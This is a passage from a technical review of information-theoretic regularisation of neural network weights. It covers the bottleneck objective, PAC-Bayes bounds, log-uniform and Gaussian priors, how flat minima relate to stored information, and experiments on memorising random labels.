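Adding I(y; w | x, θ) to the loss would cancel the overfitting term exactly, but computing it requires knowing θ. In the example, one would have to know which labels were wrong, and would then have little need to train a network. Achille and Soatto judge that even approximating this term is at least as hard as fitting the model.

They replace it with a larger quantity that does not involve θ. The weights depend on θ only through the training data, so the information in the weights splits into two parts:

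I(w;D) = I(w;θ) + I(w;D | θ).

I(w;θ) is information about the underlying regularity, and I(w;D | θ) is information about chance features of the particular sample. The second part is at least as large as the overfitting term, which counts only information about the labels, so I(w;D) is an upper bound on that term. Penalising I(w;D) also penalises useful information, and the case for doing so depends on how the two parts grow.

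The useful information can never exceed the entropy of θ, however many training examples there are. In the example it stays at 6.9 nats, while memorising the wrong labels takes 0.325 nats per image, or 325,000 nats for a million images. If θ is continuous, its entropy sets no such limit, but for a model with a fixed number of parameters the useful information typically grows only with the logarithm of N. A penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit of memorising therefore removes very little useful information.

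The resulting objective is the bottleneck objective for the weights,

E[L(w)] + β I(w;D).

In the example, with the images taken as given, the objective is 693 for the guessing network, 325 + 6.9β for the network that applies the rule, and 332β for the network that stores the labels. Storing the labels gives the lowest value when β is below 1, applying the rule when β is between 1 and about 53, and guessing when β is above that. The threshold at 1 does not depend on the error rate or the number of images, because each additional nat about the wrong labels lowers the loss by exactly one nat. Similarly, according to a 2019 lecture from Achille's course *Representation Learning, Information Theory and Control*, once a model has learned all the structure in the data, it must store one more bit to reduce the loss by one bit. When the labels are completely random, there is no rule to learn, and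 the theory predicts a direct switch from memorising everything to memorising nothing at β = 1. Achille and Soatto went on to test this prediction.

Soatto and Achille (2019), in *The Emergence Theory of Representation Learning*, call the bottleneck on activations "wishful thinking" as a training criterion because it refers to unseen test data. It is still linked to the bottleneck on weights, at least in a single layer with multiplicative noise and uncorrelated inputs. For that case, they prove upper and lower bounds on the sum of the information in the activations and a measure of how strongly the activations depend on one another. Both bounds fall as the estimated information in the weights falls.

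### Replacing mutual information with a KL divergence

Nobody can compute the average posterior q(w), so Achille and Soatto replace I(w;D) with the KL divergence to a fixed prior p(w). To see how much this adds, write

log [q(w | D)/p(w)] = log [q(w | D)/q(w)] + log [q(w)/p(w)]

and average over datasets and weights:

E[KL(q(w | D) ‖ p(w))] = I(w;D) + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The last term is the excess over I(w;D). It is never negative, and it is zero only when p(w) is the average posterior. Suppose that training always puts a weight in one of four cells, each equally often, and that the prior is uniform over a thousand cells. The weight then holds log 4 = 1.39 nats about the data, but the KL divergence is log 1,000 = 6.91 nats. The excess of 5.52 nats arises because the prior does not reflect where training tends to end up.

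With this substitution the objective for a given training set becomes

E[L(w)] + β KL(q(w | D) ‖ p(w)),

where the expectation is over the posterior alone. Since the penalty is now at least as large as I(w;D), memorising can stop being worthwhile at a value of β below 1.

Treating the weights as independent makes the KL divergence easy to compute, because it becomes a sum over weights. Among priors that treat the weights as independent, the product of each weight's average distribution gives the tightest bound on I(w;D). The penalty then exceeds I(w;D) by the amount of dependence between the weights in the average posterior. Achille and Soatto suggest estimating each weight's average distribution by training the network many times.

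Setting β = 1 gives the objective of Hinton and van Camp, and also that of variational inference, which approximates the Bayesian posterior by a simpler distribution. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives a formula that shows how other values differ. If q may be any distribution at all, the objective is lowest when

q(w | D) ∝ p(w) exp(−L(w)/β).

For β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. For β = 1/3, the value that worked best for Kingma and colleagues, it is the Bayesian posterior for a dataset containing every training example three times. A β above 1 gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

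### The same objective from a bound on test error

Achille and Soatto reach the same formula by a second route, which does not require treating θ as random. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test loss of a network whose weights come from a posterior q(w | D). The version that they use holds on average over training sets:

E[test loss per example] ≤ [1 / (N(1 − 1/(2λ)))] · E[ L(w) + λ L_max KL(q(w | D) ‖ p(w)) ].

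Here L_max is the largest possible loss on one example, and λ is any number above 1/2 chosen before seeing the data. Apart from the factor in front, the right side is the bottleneck objective with β = λ L_max. McAllester also proves a version that holds for a single training set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever posterior one picks. This version adds log(1/δ) to the KL divergence.

His proof shows where the KL divergence comes from:

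1. Fix one weight vector before seeing the data. Its average training loss is then an average over N independent examples, and the probability that it falls far below the test loss shrinks exponentially with N.
2. Draw the weight vector from the prior instead. The same statement holds on average, because the prior does not depend on the data.
3. For any function f of the weights, the average of f over the posterior is at most KL(q‖p) + log E[exp f], where this last average is over the prior. Choosing f as N times a measure of the gap between test loss and training loss carries the result from the prior to the posterior, with the KL divergence as an added cost.

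Step 2 fails if someone fits the prior to the training set, as Hinton and van Camp did with their mixture of Gaussians.

McAllester credits John Langford with the observation that the best prior for the averaged bound is again the average posterior. With that prior, the KL divergence becomes I(w;D), so the original bottleneck objective is the tightest bound in the family. McAllester adds that there is no known algorithm for minimising this bound, whereas the formula above solves the problem for a fixed prior.

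The equivalence has limits. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so L_max is finite only if the loss is clipped. Achille and Soatto propose clipping it at the level of chance, which for ten classes is log 10 = 2.30 nats. Since λ must exceed 1/2, the bound then covers only β above 1.15, which excludes β = 1. The factor in front also grows without limit as λ approaches 1/2.

For a network trained on 50,000 examples, with an average training loss of 0.1 nats, ten classes and λ = 1, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats gives a bound on the test loss of 0.66 nats. A KL divergence of 25,000 nats gives a bound of 2.50 nats, which is vacuous because it exceeds the clipped maximum loss of 2.30. The bound is useful only when the KL divergence is small compared with the number of examples.

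### A closed form that counts digits

To get a formula they could compute for a whole network, Achille and Soatto adopted the log-uniform prior and multiplicative noise from the work on dropout. They chose log-normal noise ε, where log ε is Gaussian with mean −α/2 and variance α, so ε has mean 1.

On the scale of log|w|, the posterior for a weight is then Gaussian with variance α, and the prior is flat. Changing the scale leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The KL divergence from any distribution to a flat one is a constant minus the entropy of the distribution, and the entropy of a Gaussian with variance α is ½ log(2πeα). Summed over all weights, the penalty is

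KL(q(w | D) ‖ p(w)) = −½ Σ log αᵢ + C.

The published proof reverses the sign of the entropy, but the result is correct. It depends only on the relative precision of each weight, not on the trained values ŵᵢ. A weight with α = 0.01 varies by about 10% and contributes 2.30 nats, while one with α = 0.0001 varies by about 1% and contributes 4.61. Each additional decimal digit of precision adds log 10 = 2.30 nats.

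Gaussian noise has no exact formula of this kind, but Molchanov and colleagues fitted an approximation that is accurate to within 0.009 nats for every α. Achille and Soatto used Gaussian noise in some of their experiments because it made training slightly more stable. The table compares the penalty per weight, using C = 0 for log-normal noise and, for Gaussian noise, Molchanov and colleagues' constant, which gives a weight with infinite noise zero penalty.

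| α | Log-normal noise (nats) | Gaussian noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.61 | 5.24 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 100 | −2.30 | 0.01 |

For small noise the two columns differ by nearly a constant. For large noise the Gaussian value levels off, while the log-normal value keeps falling and goes below zero. An amount of information can't be negative, so the log-normal values are meaningful only as differences between settings of the same network. Training depends only on these differences. Achille and Soatto also used the formula to bound the information in the weights at a flat minimum.

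### The price of an improper prior

The constant C is arbitrary because the log-uniform prior is improper. The area under 1/|w| diverges both near zero and for large weights, so no scaling factor turns it into a probability distribution. No code can be built from it, so the KL divergence to it is not the length of any message, and the true value of that divergence is infinite. Putting this value into McAllester's inequality gives an infinite bound on the test loss. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their model makes the bound vacuous.

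This pair of a log-normal posterior and a log-uniform prior can also harm training. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* that the expected loss stays bounded as the noise grows, while the penalty keeps falling. The global optimum is therefore infinite noise, where the posterior equals the prior and the network has learned nothing from the data. The flatness result relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss, which does give a finite optimum because the expected loss then rises in proportion to α.

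Neklyudov and colleagues repaired the prior by cutting it off at both ends. Computers can store only a limited range of numbers, so they restricted log ε to an interval from a to b and truncated the posterior to match. When the noise fits comfortably inside the interval, the cost of one noise variable is approximately

log(b − a) − ½ log(2πe) − ½ log α.

Truncation replaces the arbitrary constant with a definite number that depends on the interval. For the range of single-precision numbers, from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, it is 3.75 nats per variable. For a range from 1/256 to 256, it is 0.99. With the wider range, a million variables at α = 0.01 contribute about 6 million nats. For 50,000 examples, ten classes and λ = 1, the bound on the test loss is then finite but too large to be useful, at more than 550 nats per example, whereas guessing gives a loss of 2.30.

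Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, raised a separate objection to the Bayesian reading of the method. A Bayesian posterior is the prior times the probability of the data, divided by a normalising total. The log-uniform prior has infinite mass near w = 0, and a network with one weight set to zero still gives the training labels nonzero probability. The total is therefore infinite, so the posterior the method is meant to approximate does not exist. An earlier version of the paper (2017) was titled *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*.

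Truncating the prior does not make this interpretation valid, because the result then depends on the truncation points. Hron and colleagues work through a logistic regression with one weight and one observation. In their formula, allowing |w| to range from 0.007 to 148 gives a posterior mean of about 15. Widening the range to between 0.00005 and 22,026 raises the mean to about 1,100 with the same data. With other ways of widening the interval, the mean tends to zero or to any chosen positive number.

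Hron and colleagues also explain why the method still works in practice. For Gaussian noise, the part of the KL divergence that varies during training depends only on the ratio of a weight's mean to its standard deviation, and it rises steadily with that ratio. The penalty therefore favours small, noisy weights, and it is well behaved even though the posterior is not. They recommend treating the method as ordinary loss minimisation with a penalty, and note that the penalty's strength can then be any positive value.

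This is less of a problem for Achille and Soatto than for the dropout papers. Achille and Soatto define q(w | D) as whatever distribution training produces, without claiming that it approximates a Bayesian posterior, and β was adjustable from the start. They do lose the absolute scale, so their formula can show that one setting of a network stores fewer nats than another, but not how many nats either stores. It also cannot be used to compare networks of different sizes, because C grows with the number of weights.

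Later work uses the log-uniform prior mainly to prune networks. *BMRS* (2024) uses the truncated prior and truncated log-normal posterior to derive a rule for removing whole structures without a hand-tuned threshold. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) uses a proper two-level prior, which keeps the KL divergence finite. Achille and Soatto describe a Gaussian prior and posterior as the simpler way to get a usable guarantee on test error, and Achille's 2019 lecture makes that choice. A Gaussian prior has a definite scale, so its KL divergence has a definite value in nats, but it also penalises the size of each weight, which the log-uniform prior does not.

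## 2017 to 2019: deriving low information from flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum takes few bits to describe. The bottleneck objective for the weights provides a way to calculate how much information is needed. Given the loss around a minimum, one finds the posterior that minimises the expected loss plus β KL(q‖p), then calculates its KL divergence from the prior. The result depends on which posteriors are allowed. With no restriction, the result is a volume. The Gaussian posteriors that Achille and colleagues used in 2019 give something close to the log-determinant of the Hessian, and the log-normal noise that Achille and Soatto used in 2017 gives a bound containing the trace.

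### The best posterior of any shape

McAllester's formula gives the best posterior when q may be any distribution:

q\*(w) = p(w) exp(−L(w)/β) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(w) exp(−L(w)/β) dw.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that q\* is optimal, solve this equation for the loss, which gives L(w) = β [log p(w) − log q\*(w) − log Z]. Averaging over any posterior q and adding β KL(q‖p) then gives

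E[L(w)] + β KL(q‖p) = β KL(q‖q\*) − β log Z.

Only the KL divergence on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q\*. The objective's minimum is therefore −β log Z. Using a simpler posterior, such as a Gaussian, raises the objective above this minimum by β KL(q‖q\*).

Z is the average of exp(−L/β) over the prior. A weight vector whose loss is far below β contributes nearly its full prior probability, and one whose loss is far above β contributes almost nothing. So Z is roughly the share of the prior volume where the loss is low, and a larger share means a lower objective.

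In the earlier example of one weight between −1 and 1, suppose the loss is zero inside an interval of width 0.2 and enormous outside it. Then Z = 0.1, and the information is again 2.30 nats. If the interval is twice as wide, the information falls to log 5 = 1.61 nats. Adding a second, separate interval of width 0.2 instead lowers it by the same amount, because Z depends on the total width of the intervals, wherever they lie in the range.

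The link from volume to information does not need a Hessian. The information in q\* is −log Z minus the expected loss divided by β, so it is at most −log Z. If a share v of the prior has loss at most ε, then Z is at least v exp(−ε/β), and therefore

KL(q\*‖p) ≤ ε/β + log(1/v).

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) uses this lower bound on Z to derive an upper bound on the gap between test and training loss for a single weight vector drawn from q\*. When the training loss is small, the gap is at most about Λ/N. Λ is measured in nats and is smaller when more of the prior volume has a training loss similar to or lower than that of the drawn vector. The upper bound holds with high probability and assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

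Maurer writes the exponent with an inverse temperature, which equals N/β in our notation. Most earlier bounds for this posterior become vacuous when the inverse temperature exceeds N, or equivalently when β is below 1. Those bounds don't depend on the data, so they must also hold for random labels, and at such a β a network can lower its regularised loss by memorising random labels. Maurer's bound depends on the data and can stay useful when β is below 1.

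Maurer illustrates the bound with 10,000 training examples, an inverse temperature of 100,000 and a gap of 0.01. The bound then requires the good weight vectors to occupy only about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of the prior. This is a weak requirement, but nobody could measure so small a share by sampling weights from the prior, and he concedes that the bound seems incomputable.

The volume in his bound is also a total over all minima. A weight vector drawn from a narrow minimum therefore gets a better guarantee if a wide one elsewhere has an equally low loss, which Maurer calls "an at first puzzling cooperative phenomenon". Wide minima contribute most of the volume, so the result supports the case for flatness, but it does not score each minimum separately. A separate score requires a posterior that stays near one minimum.

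### A Gaussian cloud around one minimum

Achille and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance λ² for every weight, and a Gaussian posterior centred at a local minimum w\* with an adjustable covariance matrix Σ. Their derivation has four steps.

1. For k weights, the KL divergence between the two Gaussians is ½ [‖w\*‖²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² + k log λ² − log det Σ − k], where tr is the trace.
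2. Near the minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so its expected value under the posterior is L(w\*) + ½ tr(HΣ).
3. Along a direction with curvature hᵢ, let the posterior have variance sᵢ. The part of the objective that depends on sᵢ is ½hᵢsᵢ + ½β(sᵢ/λ² − log sᵢ). More noise raises the loss and lowers the cost of precision.
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ = β/(hᵢ + β/λ²). In matrix form, Σ = β(H + (β/λ²)I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

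Write rᵢ = λ²hᵢ/β. Substituting the best covariance into the KL divergence gives the information in the weights:

KL(q‖p) = ½ Σ [log(1 + rᵢ) + 1/(1 + rᵢ) − 1] + ‖w\*‖²/2λ².

The sum runs over all k directions. Each bracket is zero when the curvature is zero and increases with the curvature, so flattening any direction without changing the others lowers the information.

In the published version, Achille and colleagues drop the factor ½ from the quadratic term in step 2, which has the same effect as doubling every curvature and adds at most 0.35 nats per direction. In the final formula they also subtract k instead of the k/2 that the KL divergence gives. For a million weights this second slip amounts to 500,000 nats, but it is the same at every minimum of a given network, so it doesn't affect comparisons between minima.

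Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, include the factor of ½ and find that the best covariance tends to βH⁻¹ as λ grows. They note that this agrees with the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. At β = 1, the posterior stores each weight about as precisely as the data can determine it.

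### What a curvature costs

With λ = β = 1, rᵢ is the curvature. The table shows the contribution of one direction, without the term for the size of the weights.

| Curvature | Standard deviation of the posterior | Information (nats) | Expected rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

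In the two sharp directions, reducing the curvature a hundredfold lets the weights vary ten times as much and reduces the information by about 2.3 nats, the amount in one decimal digit. In the flattest direction, the posterior is almost identical to the prior, so the data have barely constrained the weights there.

Directions with curvature well above β/λ² each add roughly half the logarithm of their curvature to the information in the weights, while directions well below it add almost none. Raising β raises this threshold, so fewer directions add much information.

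The loss is a sum over the N training examples, so its curvatures grow roughly in proportion to N. The information in each well-determined direction therefore grows as about ½ log N nats. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only 2.3 nats per direction, and the case for penalising all the information depends on this slow growth.

Achille and colleagues checked whether the Fisher matrix, their substitute for the Hessian, behaves like a measure of learned information. Its log-determinant rose with the complexity of the class boundary in a small network that classifies points in the plane. Its trace was smaller in image networks trained on fewer CIFAR-10 classes. Both results fit the theory, but fewer classes also meant fewer training images, so the second experiment does not isolate the effect of task difficulty.

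### Between the trace and the log-determinant

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, had already put the best Gaussian covariance back into the full objective. With the factor ½ restored, their result is

L(w\*) + β‖w\*‖²/2λ² + ½β Σ log(1 + rᵢ).

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary training with weight decay. The last is a curvature penalty that includes both the information about each direction and the rise in loss caused by the noise.

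For large rᵢ, the penalty is ½β times the log-determinant of H, plus a constant. For small rᵢ, log(1 + rᵢ) is close to rᵢ, and the penalty becomes ½λ² times the trace of H. The penalty therefore increases with the log-determinant when the prior is wide and with the trace when it is narrow.

This matters for the valley and the bowl introduced earlier, which the trace and the log-determinant rank in opposite orders. Here is the information at each minimum for β = 1, again without the term for the size of the weights:

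| Prior standard deviation λ | Valley (curvatures 100 and 0.01) | Bowl (curvatures 10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 8.22 | 10.51 |

Under the narrow prior, the valley holds more information than the other minimum. Its level direction is so flat that the posterior there already fills the prior, so extra flatness doesn't reduce the information. Under the wide prior, extra flatness in that direction still reduces the information, and the valley holds 2.29 nats less than the other minimum, almost exactly half the difference of 4.61 between the log-determinants. The claim that flat minima have low information is therefore incomplete without the width of the prior.

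As λ goes to infinity, comparisons between minima with positive curvatures stop depending on λ and depend only on the log-determinant. But the KL divergence itself grows without limit, by log λ for each direction, and Achille and colleagues warn that bounds on the test error become vacuous, as they do for the log-uniform prior.

### Why distance from the prior's centre also costs

The term ‖w\*‖²/2λ² does not depend on curvature. With λ = 1, a weight of 3 adds 4.5 nats, more than a curvature of 10,000 does. A flat minimum far from the centre of the prior can therefore hold more information, by this measure, than a sharp one close to it. The prior assigns shorter codes to more probable weights, so a region far from its centre has a long code even if it is wide.

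Part of this cost comes from fixing the posterior's mean at w\*. For a quadratic loss, the unrestricted optimum q\* is also Gaussian, but its mean lies between w\* and the centre of the prior. Suppose a weight has the trained value 3 and curvature h = 0.01, with λ = β = 1. The centred posterior adds 4.5 to the objective for its mean's distance from the prior's centre. For q\* the corresponding term is w\*²/(2(λ² + β/h)), or 0.04, because the mean can move close to the prior's centre with little effect on the loss. At a curvature of 100 the terms are 4.50 and 4.46, so the restriction matters only in flat directions.

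Large networks have many flat directions. If the initial weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation λ, a weight that training never moves still adds half a nat to the penalty on average, although it holds no information about the data. A million such weights add 500,000 nats. Centring the prior at the initial weights w₀, which are set before training, avoids this. The penalty becomes ‖w\* − w₀‖²/2λ², to which unmoved weights add nothing.

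*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compares both choices. One of its measures contains ‖w‖²/4σ² and another ‖w − w₀‖²/4σ², where σ is the size of the noise on the weights, so both scale distance by the noise the network tolerates. For a related measure, the paper also solves for the prior variance that minimises the KL divergence.

For example, suppose every weight has moved a distance d from w₀ and tolerates noise with standard deviation s. The best prior variance is then d² + s², and the information is ½ log(1 + d²/s²) per weight. With d = 1 and s = 0.1, this is 2.31 nats. It falls to 0.80 nats if the minimum tolerates five times as much noise, or if the weights move only a fifth as far from w₀. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot use the exact best variance without further adjustment, because that variance depends on the trained weights.

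*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) also centres a Gaussian prior at the initial weights. It measures curvature relative to the Fisher matrix and derives a PAC-Bayes bound that rises with sharpness. To simplify the term for weight precision, the proof uses the inequality x − 1 − log x ≤ x, where x is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. That inequality is false for x below 1/e, or about 0.37. At x = 0.01, the left side is 3.62 and the right side is 0.01. The bound therefore leaves out nearly all the information needed to store a weight precisely, which flatness is supposed to reduce.

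### Log-normal noise and the trace bound

Achille and Soatto's 2017 derivation has no prior centre, because the log-uniform prior treats all scales alike. It starts from the earlier penalty, −½ Σ log αᵢ, for trained weights ŵᵢ with log-normal noise, and sets the arbitrary constant to zero.

They work with the logarithms of the weights. A small change in log|wᵢ| moves the weight by ŵᵢ times that change, so the noise displaces weight i with variance αᵢŵᵢ². Since the noise on different weights is independent, only the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ of the Hessian affect the expected loss, and the objective is approximately

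L(ŵ) + ½ Σ αᵢŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ − ½β Σ log αᵢ.

Setting the derivative with respect to αᵢ to zero gives αᵢ = β/(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ). The information is then

½ Σ [log ŵᵢ² + log Hᵢᵢ − log β].

The information in a weight again grows as half the logarithm of the curvature, so a sharper minimum requires more information. So does a larger weight, because specifying it to the same absolute precision takes more significant digits. The product ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ measures curvature with respect to relative changes in a weight, which is relevant to the later objection about rescaled weights.

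The last step brings in the trace. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms of several positive numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. For K weights, this means that Σ log ŵᵢ² is at most K log(‖ŵ‖²/K), and Σ log Hᵢᵢ is at most K log(tr(H)/K). The information is therefore at most

½K [log ‖ŵ‖² + log tr(H) − log(K²β)].

Achille and Soatto have β/2 where this formula has β, because they drop the factor ½ from the quadratic term here too. They write the trace as the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The two are equal at a minimum of the loss.

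The proposition in the main text of their paper also has an extra K in front of the last logarithm, which the final line of their proof does not have. The error matters because, for a million weights and β = 1, the extra factor would put the bound at about minus 13 trillion nats for any realistic weights and curvatures. The faulty formula reappears in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) and *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté, 2019). The second paper cites it when explaining why a flat minimum lets one store the weights at lower precision, and that explanation holds with the corrected formula.

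Even when correct, the trace bound can be loose. With both trained weights equal to 1 and β = 1, the bowl has 2.30 nats of information, and its bound is also 2.30 because Jensen's inequality is exact when all the terms are equal. The valley has 0 nats, but its bound is 3.91. Comparing only the bounds would therefore suggest that the valley holds more information than the bowl, while the formula from which the bounds are derived gives the opposite order.

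Independent noise also increases the information in the weights when the flat directions don't line up with individual weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes have the same problem. Suppose a loss depends almost entirely on the sum of two weights, and its Hessian has diagonal entries of 100 and off-diagonal entries of 99.99. If both trained weights are 1 and β = 1, independent noise gives 4.61 nats, while noise that raises one weight as it lowers the other gives only 0.35.

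### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

The Gaussian and log-normal results both assume that the weights are at a local minimum, that the loss is quadratic over the whole width of the posterior, and that the chosen family of noise adequately describes how far the weights can be perturbed without raising the loss much. If the weights are not at a minimum, the curvature may be negative in some directions. In the Gaussian case with λ = β = 1, a curvature below −1 makes the approximate objective fall without limit as the noise grows, so there is no optimal covariance. Achille and colleagues avoid this by using the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, instead of the curvature. The formula then gives an answer at any point in training, but when the network does not fit the data well, the Fisher matrix can differ considerably from the curvature of the loss.

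Achille and colleagues require β to be small to justify the quadratic approximation, reasoning that the covariance is proportional to β, so a small β keeps the posterior close to w\*. This is true only in directions whose curvature is well above β/λ². In a direction with curvature 0.01 and λ = 1, the posterior has standard deviation 1.00 at β = 1, 0.71 at β = 0.01, and 0.10 only at β = 0.0001. At that last value the direction adds 1.81 nats of information, as much as a curvature of 100 adds at β = 1. A flat direction therefore adds almost no information only if the loss stays quadratic, and nearly level, over the full width of the prior. The Hessian at a single point cannot guarantee this, because the loss may rise steeply a short distance away.

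Log-normal noise has the same weakness in a more extreme form. For a weight of 0.5 with curvature 0.01 and β = 1, the best αᵢ is 400. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 20, so typical draws differ by factors of hundreds of millions, far outside any region where a quadratic approximation could hold. Achille and Soatto also neglect a shift of αᵢ/2 in the mean of the log-normal noise, which matters little when αᵢ is 0.01 but a great deal when it is 400. Their formula is most trustworthy for weights in sharp directions, where αᵢ is small.

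The volume formula avoids these problems because it uses the actual loss everywhere, but it gives no practical way to compute Z. Sampling from q\* is possible in principle, and later experiments tried it.

### Why a sharp minimum can still hold little information

In the Gaussian formula, flatness and low information imply each other to some extent. Every direction in weight space adds a non-negative amount of information, so with λ = β = 1, a total of 1.81 nats rules out any curvature much above 100. For the mutual information I(w;D), the implication runs only from flatness to low information, because the KL divergence is only an upper bound on I(w;D).

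If training produced the same narrow posterior for every dataset, I(w;D) would be zero however sharp the minimum, but the KL divergence to a wide prior could still be thousands of nats. A better-placed prior removes this excess. With β = 1, a curvature of 10,000 adds 4.11 nats to the divergence under a prior with λ = 1, and 0.10 nats under a prior with λ = 0.01 if that prior's centre is close to the solution.

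The trace bound further weakens the link between flatness and low information, because a large trace is compatible with a small KL divergence, as in the valley. Achille and Soatto say that low information need not imply flatness, so their result is consistent with the sharp minima that generalise well in the examples of Dinh and colleagues. Finding that flat minima generalise also does not establish that low information is the reason.

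In one experiment, Achille and colleagues estimated both quantities for a model with a single adjustable parameter that learns the mean of 100 random numbers. Under the best Gaussian prior, the information in the weights was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, while the mutual information was about 4 nats. A bound a thousand times too large is a poor measure of how much a network has memorised, but it can still be useful for ranking solutions if the two quantities rise and fall together. Achille and colleagues argue that SGD makes them do so.

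## Experiments with an explicit information penalty, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Achille and Soatto tested the prediction that a network trained with the bottleneck objective for the weights will switch from memorising random labels to ignoring them as β rises past 1. This prediction does not involve flatness. Later researchers used information penalties to compress labels, protect networks from wrong labels and train large models, but few measured flatness.

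### Random labels and the threshold at β = 1

With ten classes, a random label adds 2.30 nats to the loss if the network has not stored it, and 2.30β to the penalty if it has. If the network stores m of the N labels, the objective is

2.30(N − m) + 2.30βm = 2.30N − 2.30(1 − β)m.

The objective changes linearly with m, the number of labels stored, so the network that minimises it stores all the labels when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1. For 10,000 labels and β = 0.5, the objective is 23,026 if the network stores none and 11,513 if it stores them all. The threshold is the same for every architecture large enough to hold the labels.

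Experiments use a KL divergence in place of I(w;D), and this divergence may overstate I(w;D). If storing a label adds c nats to the divergence instead of 2.30, memorising the label lowers the total loss only when β is below 2.30/c. As β rises, a real network should therefore stop memorising abruptly at β = 1 or somewhat below it.

Achille and Soatto first trained a small version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, varying both β and the number of images. They used batches of 500 to keep the noise from SGD low, and no weight decay. At each dataset size, the network switched near β = 1 from memorising the labels to not fitting them at all. Their map of accuracy interpolates between runs, so it doesn't show exactly where the switch happens.

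They then compared the small AlexNet, All-CNN (built almost entirely from convolutional layers) and a ResNet (whose connections can skip layers) on 10,000 random labels, with β from 0.01 to 100. All three switched sharply at similar values of β, somewhat below 1, with the ResNet closest to 1. If the KL divergence overstates the information, the switch would move below 1.

A third experiment measured how much information the weights need to fit a random label. With β fixed at 0.1 and 30,000 images, Achille and Soatto corrupted a growing share of the labels, trained until the network fitted them, and computed the information in the weights. Going from real to completely random labels raised it by about 3 nats per image, compared with the 2.30 nats that a label contains. Because this is a difference between two settings of one network, the arbitrary constant in their formula cancels. At 3 nats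 per label, the switch between fitting and not fitting random labels would come at β = 0.77. The network may need fewer nats per label near the switch, because at β = 0.1 an unnecessary nat adds only 0.1 to the objective.

With real labels the network behaved differently, as the theory predicts. It still fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, and test accuracy was highest near β = 1. Achille and Soatto also plotted the test error of All-CNN on CIFAR-10 against network width and against β. The error levelled off instead of rising as the network widened. As β varied, the error followed the textbook U-shaped curve and was high when the weights held too little or too much information.

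Achille and Soatto conclude that information measures a network's complexity better than the number of weights does. The random-label results support this fairly well. The U-shaped curve is weaker evidence, because any regulariser produces one if it can be made strong enough for the network to underfit. None of these experiments tests the link to flatness. Achille and Soatto did not compute the Hessian, although they note that its trace can be estimated with little computation.

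They also tested whether a stronger penalty makes activations less sensitive to nuisances, which are changes to the input that don't bear on the label, such as clutter in front of a digit. Their theory predicts this because the information in the layers' weights limits how much the last layer's activations can reveal about the input. They placed ten small squares at random on each MNIST digit and trained classifiers at different values of β. For each classifier, they trained a second network to predict whether a set of activations came from an image with a given pattern of squares, and used its success to estimate how much the activations revealed about the clutter. That estimate fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate has no guaranteed accuracy, and the test covers one simple kind of nuisance.

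### How badly variational codes compress

Hinton and van Camp showed that at β = 1 the objective is also the length of a message. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* measures how short this message gets for image classifiers with independent Gaussian posteriors, and compares it with a "prequential" code, which never sends the weights. In the prequential code, the sender transmits a first block of labels directly. Sender and receiver both train the same network on that block, starting from the same random seed, and use it to code the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. The table gives the message length in nats per label, converted from the paper's kilobits, and the test accuracy of the network that gave the shortest message.

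| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels sent directly | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 | 10% |
| Variational code | 0.26 | 98.2% | 1.23 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.63 | 93.3% |

The paper reports inconsistent figures for the variational models. Its running text gives 0.28 nats on MNIST, and accuracies of 95.5% and 61.6%. With either set of figures, the method that directly minimises message length produces messages two to six times as long as those from a method that does not. Pruning and compressing an ordinary network before sending it is far worse, because the compressed weights alone take more than twice as many bits as the MNIST labels and about 80 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels.

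Changing the width of the Gaussian prior made little difference. The remaining possible causes are poor optimisation, the restriction to independent Gaussians, and the Bayesian code itself, which may be long even with the exact posterior. Coker and colleagues' theorem on wide networks points to the restriction to independent Gaussians. A KL divergence from this kind of training can greatly overstate how much information a network needs to store.

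The same paper also runs a small test of the threshold on a network with three hidden layers, which ordinary SGD can train to fit random MNIST labels. With variational training at β = 1 on these labels, the information in the weights fell to zero and the message became as long as the plain labels. With real labels, the weights accounted for about half of the message. The paper does not compare the flatness of the solutions.

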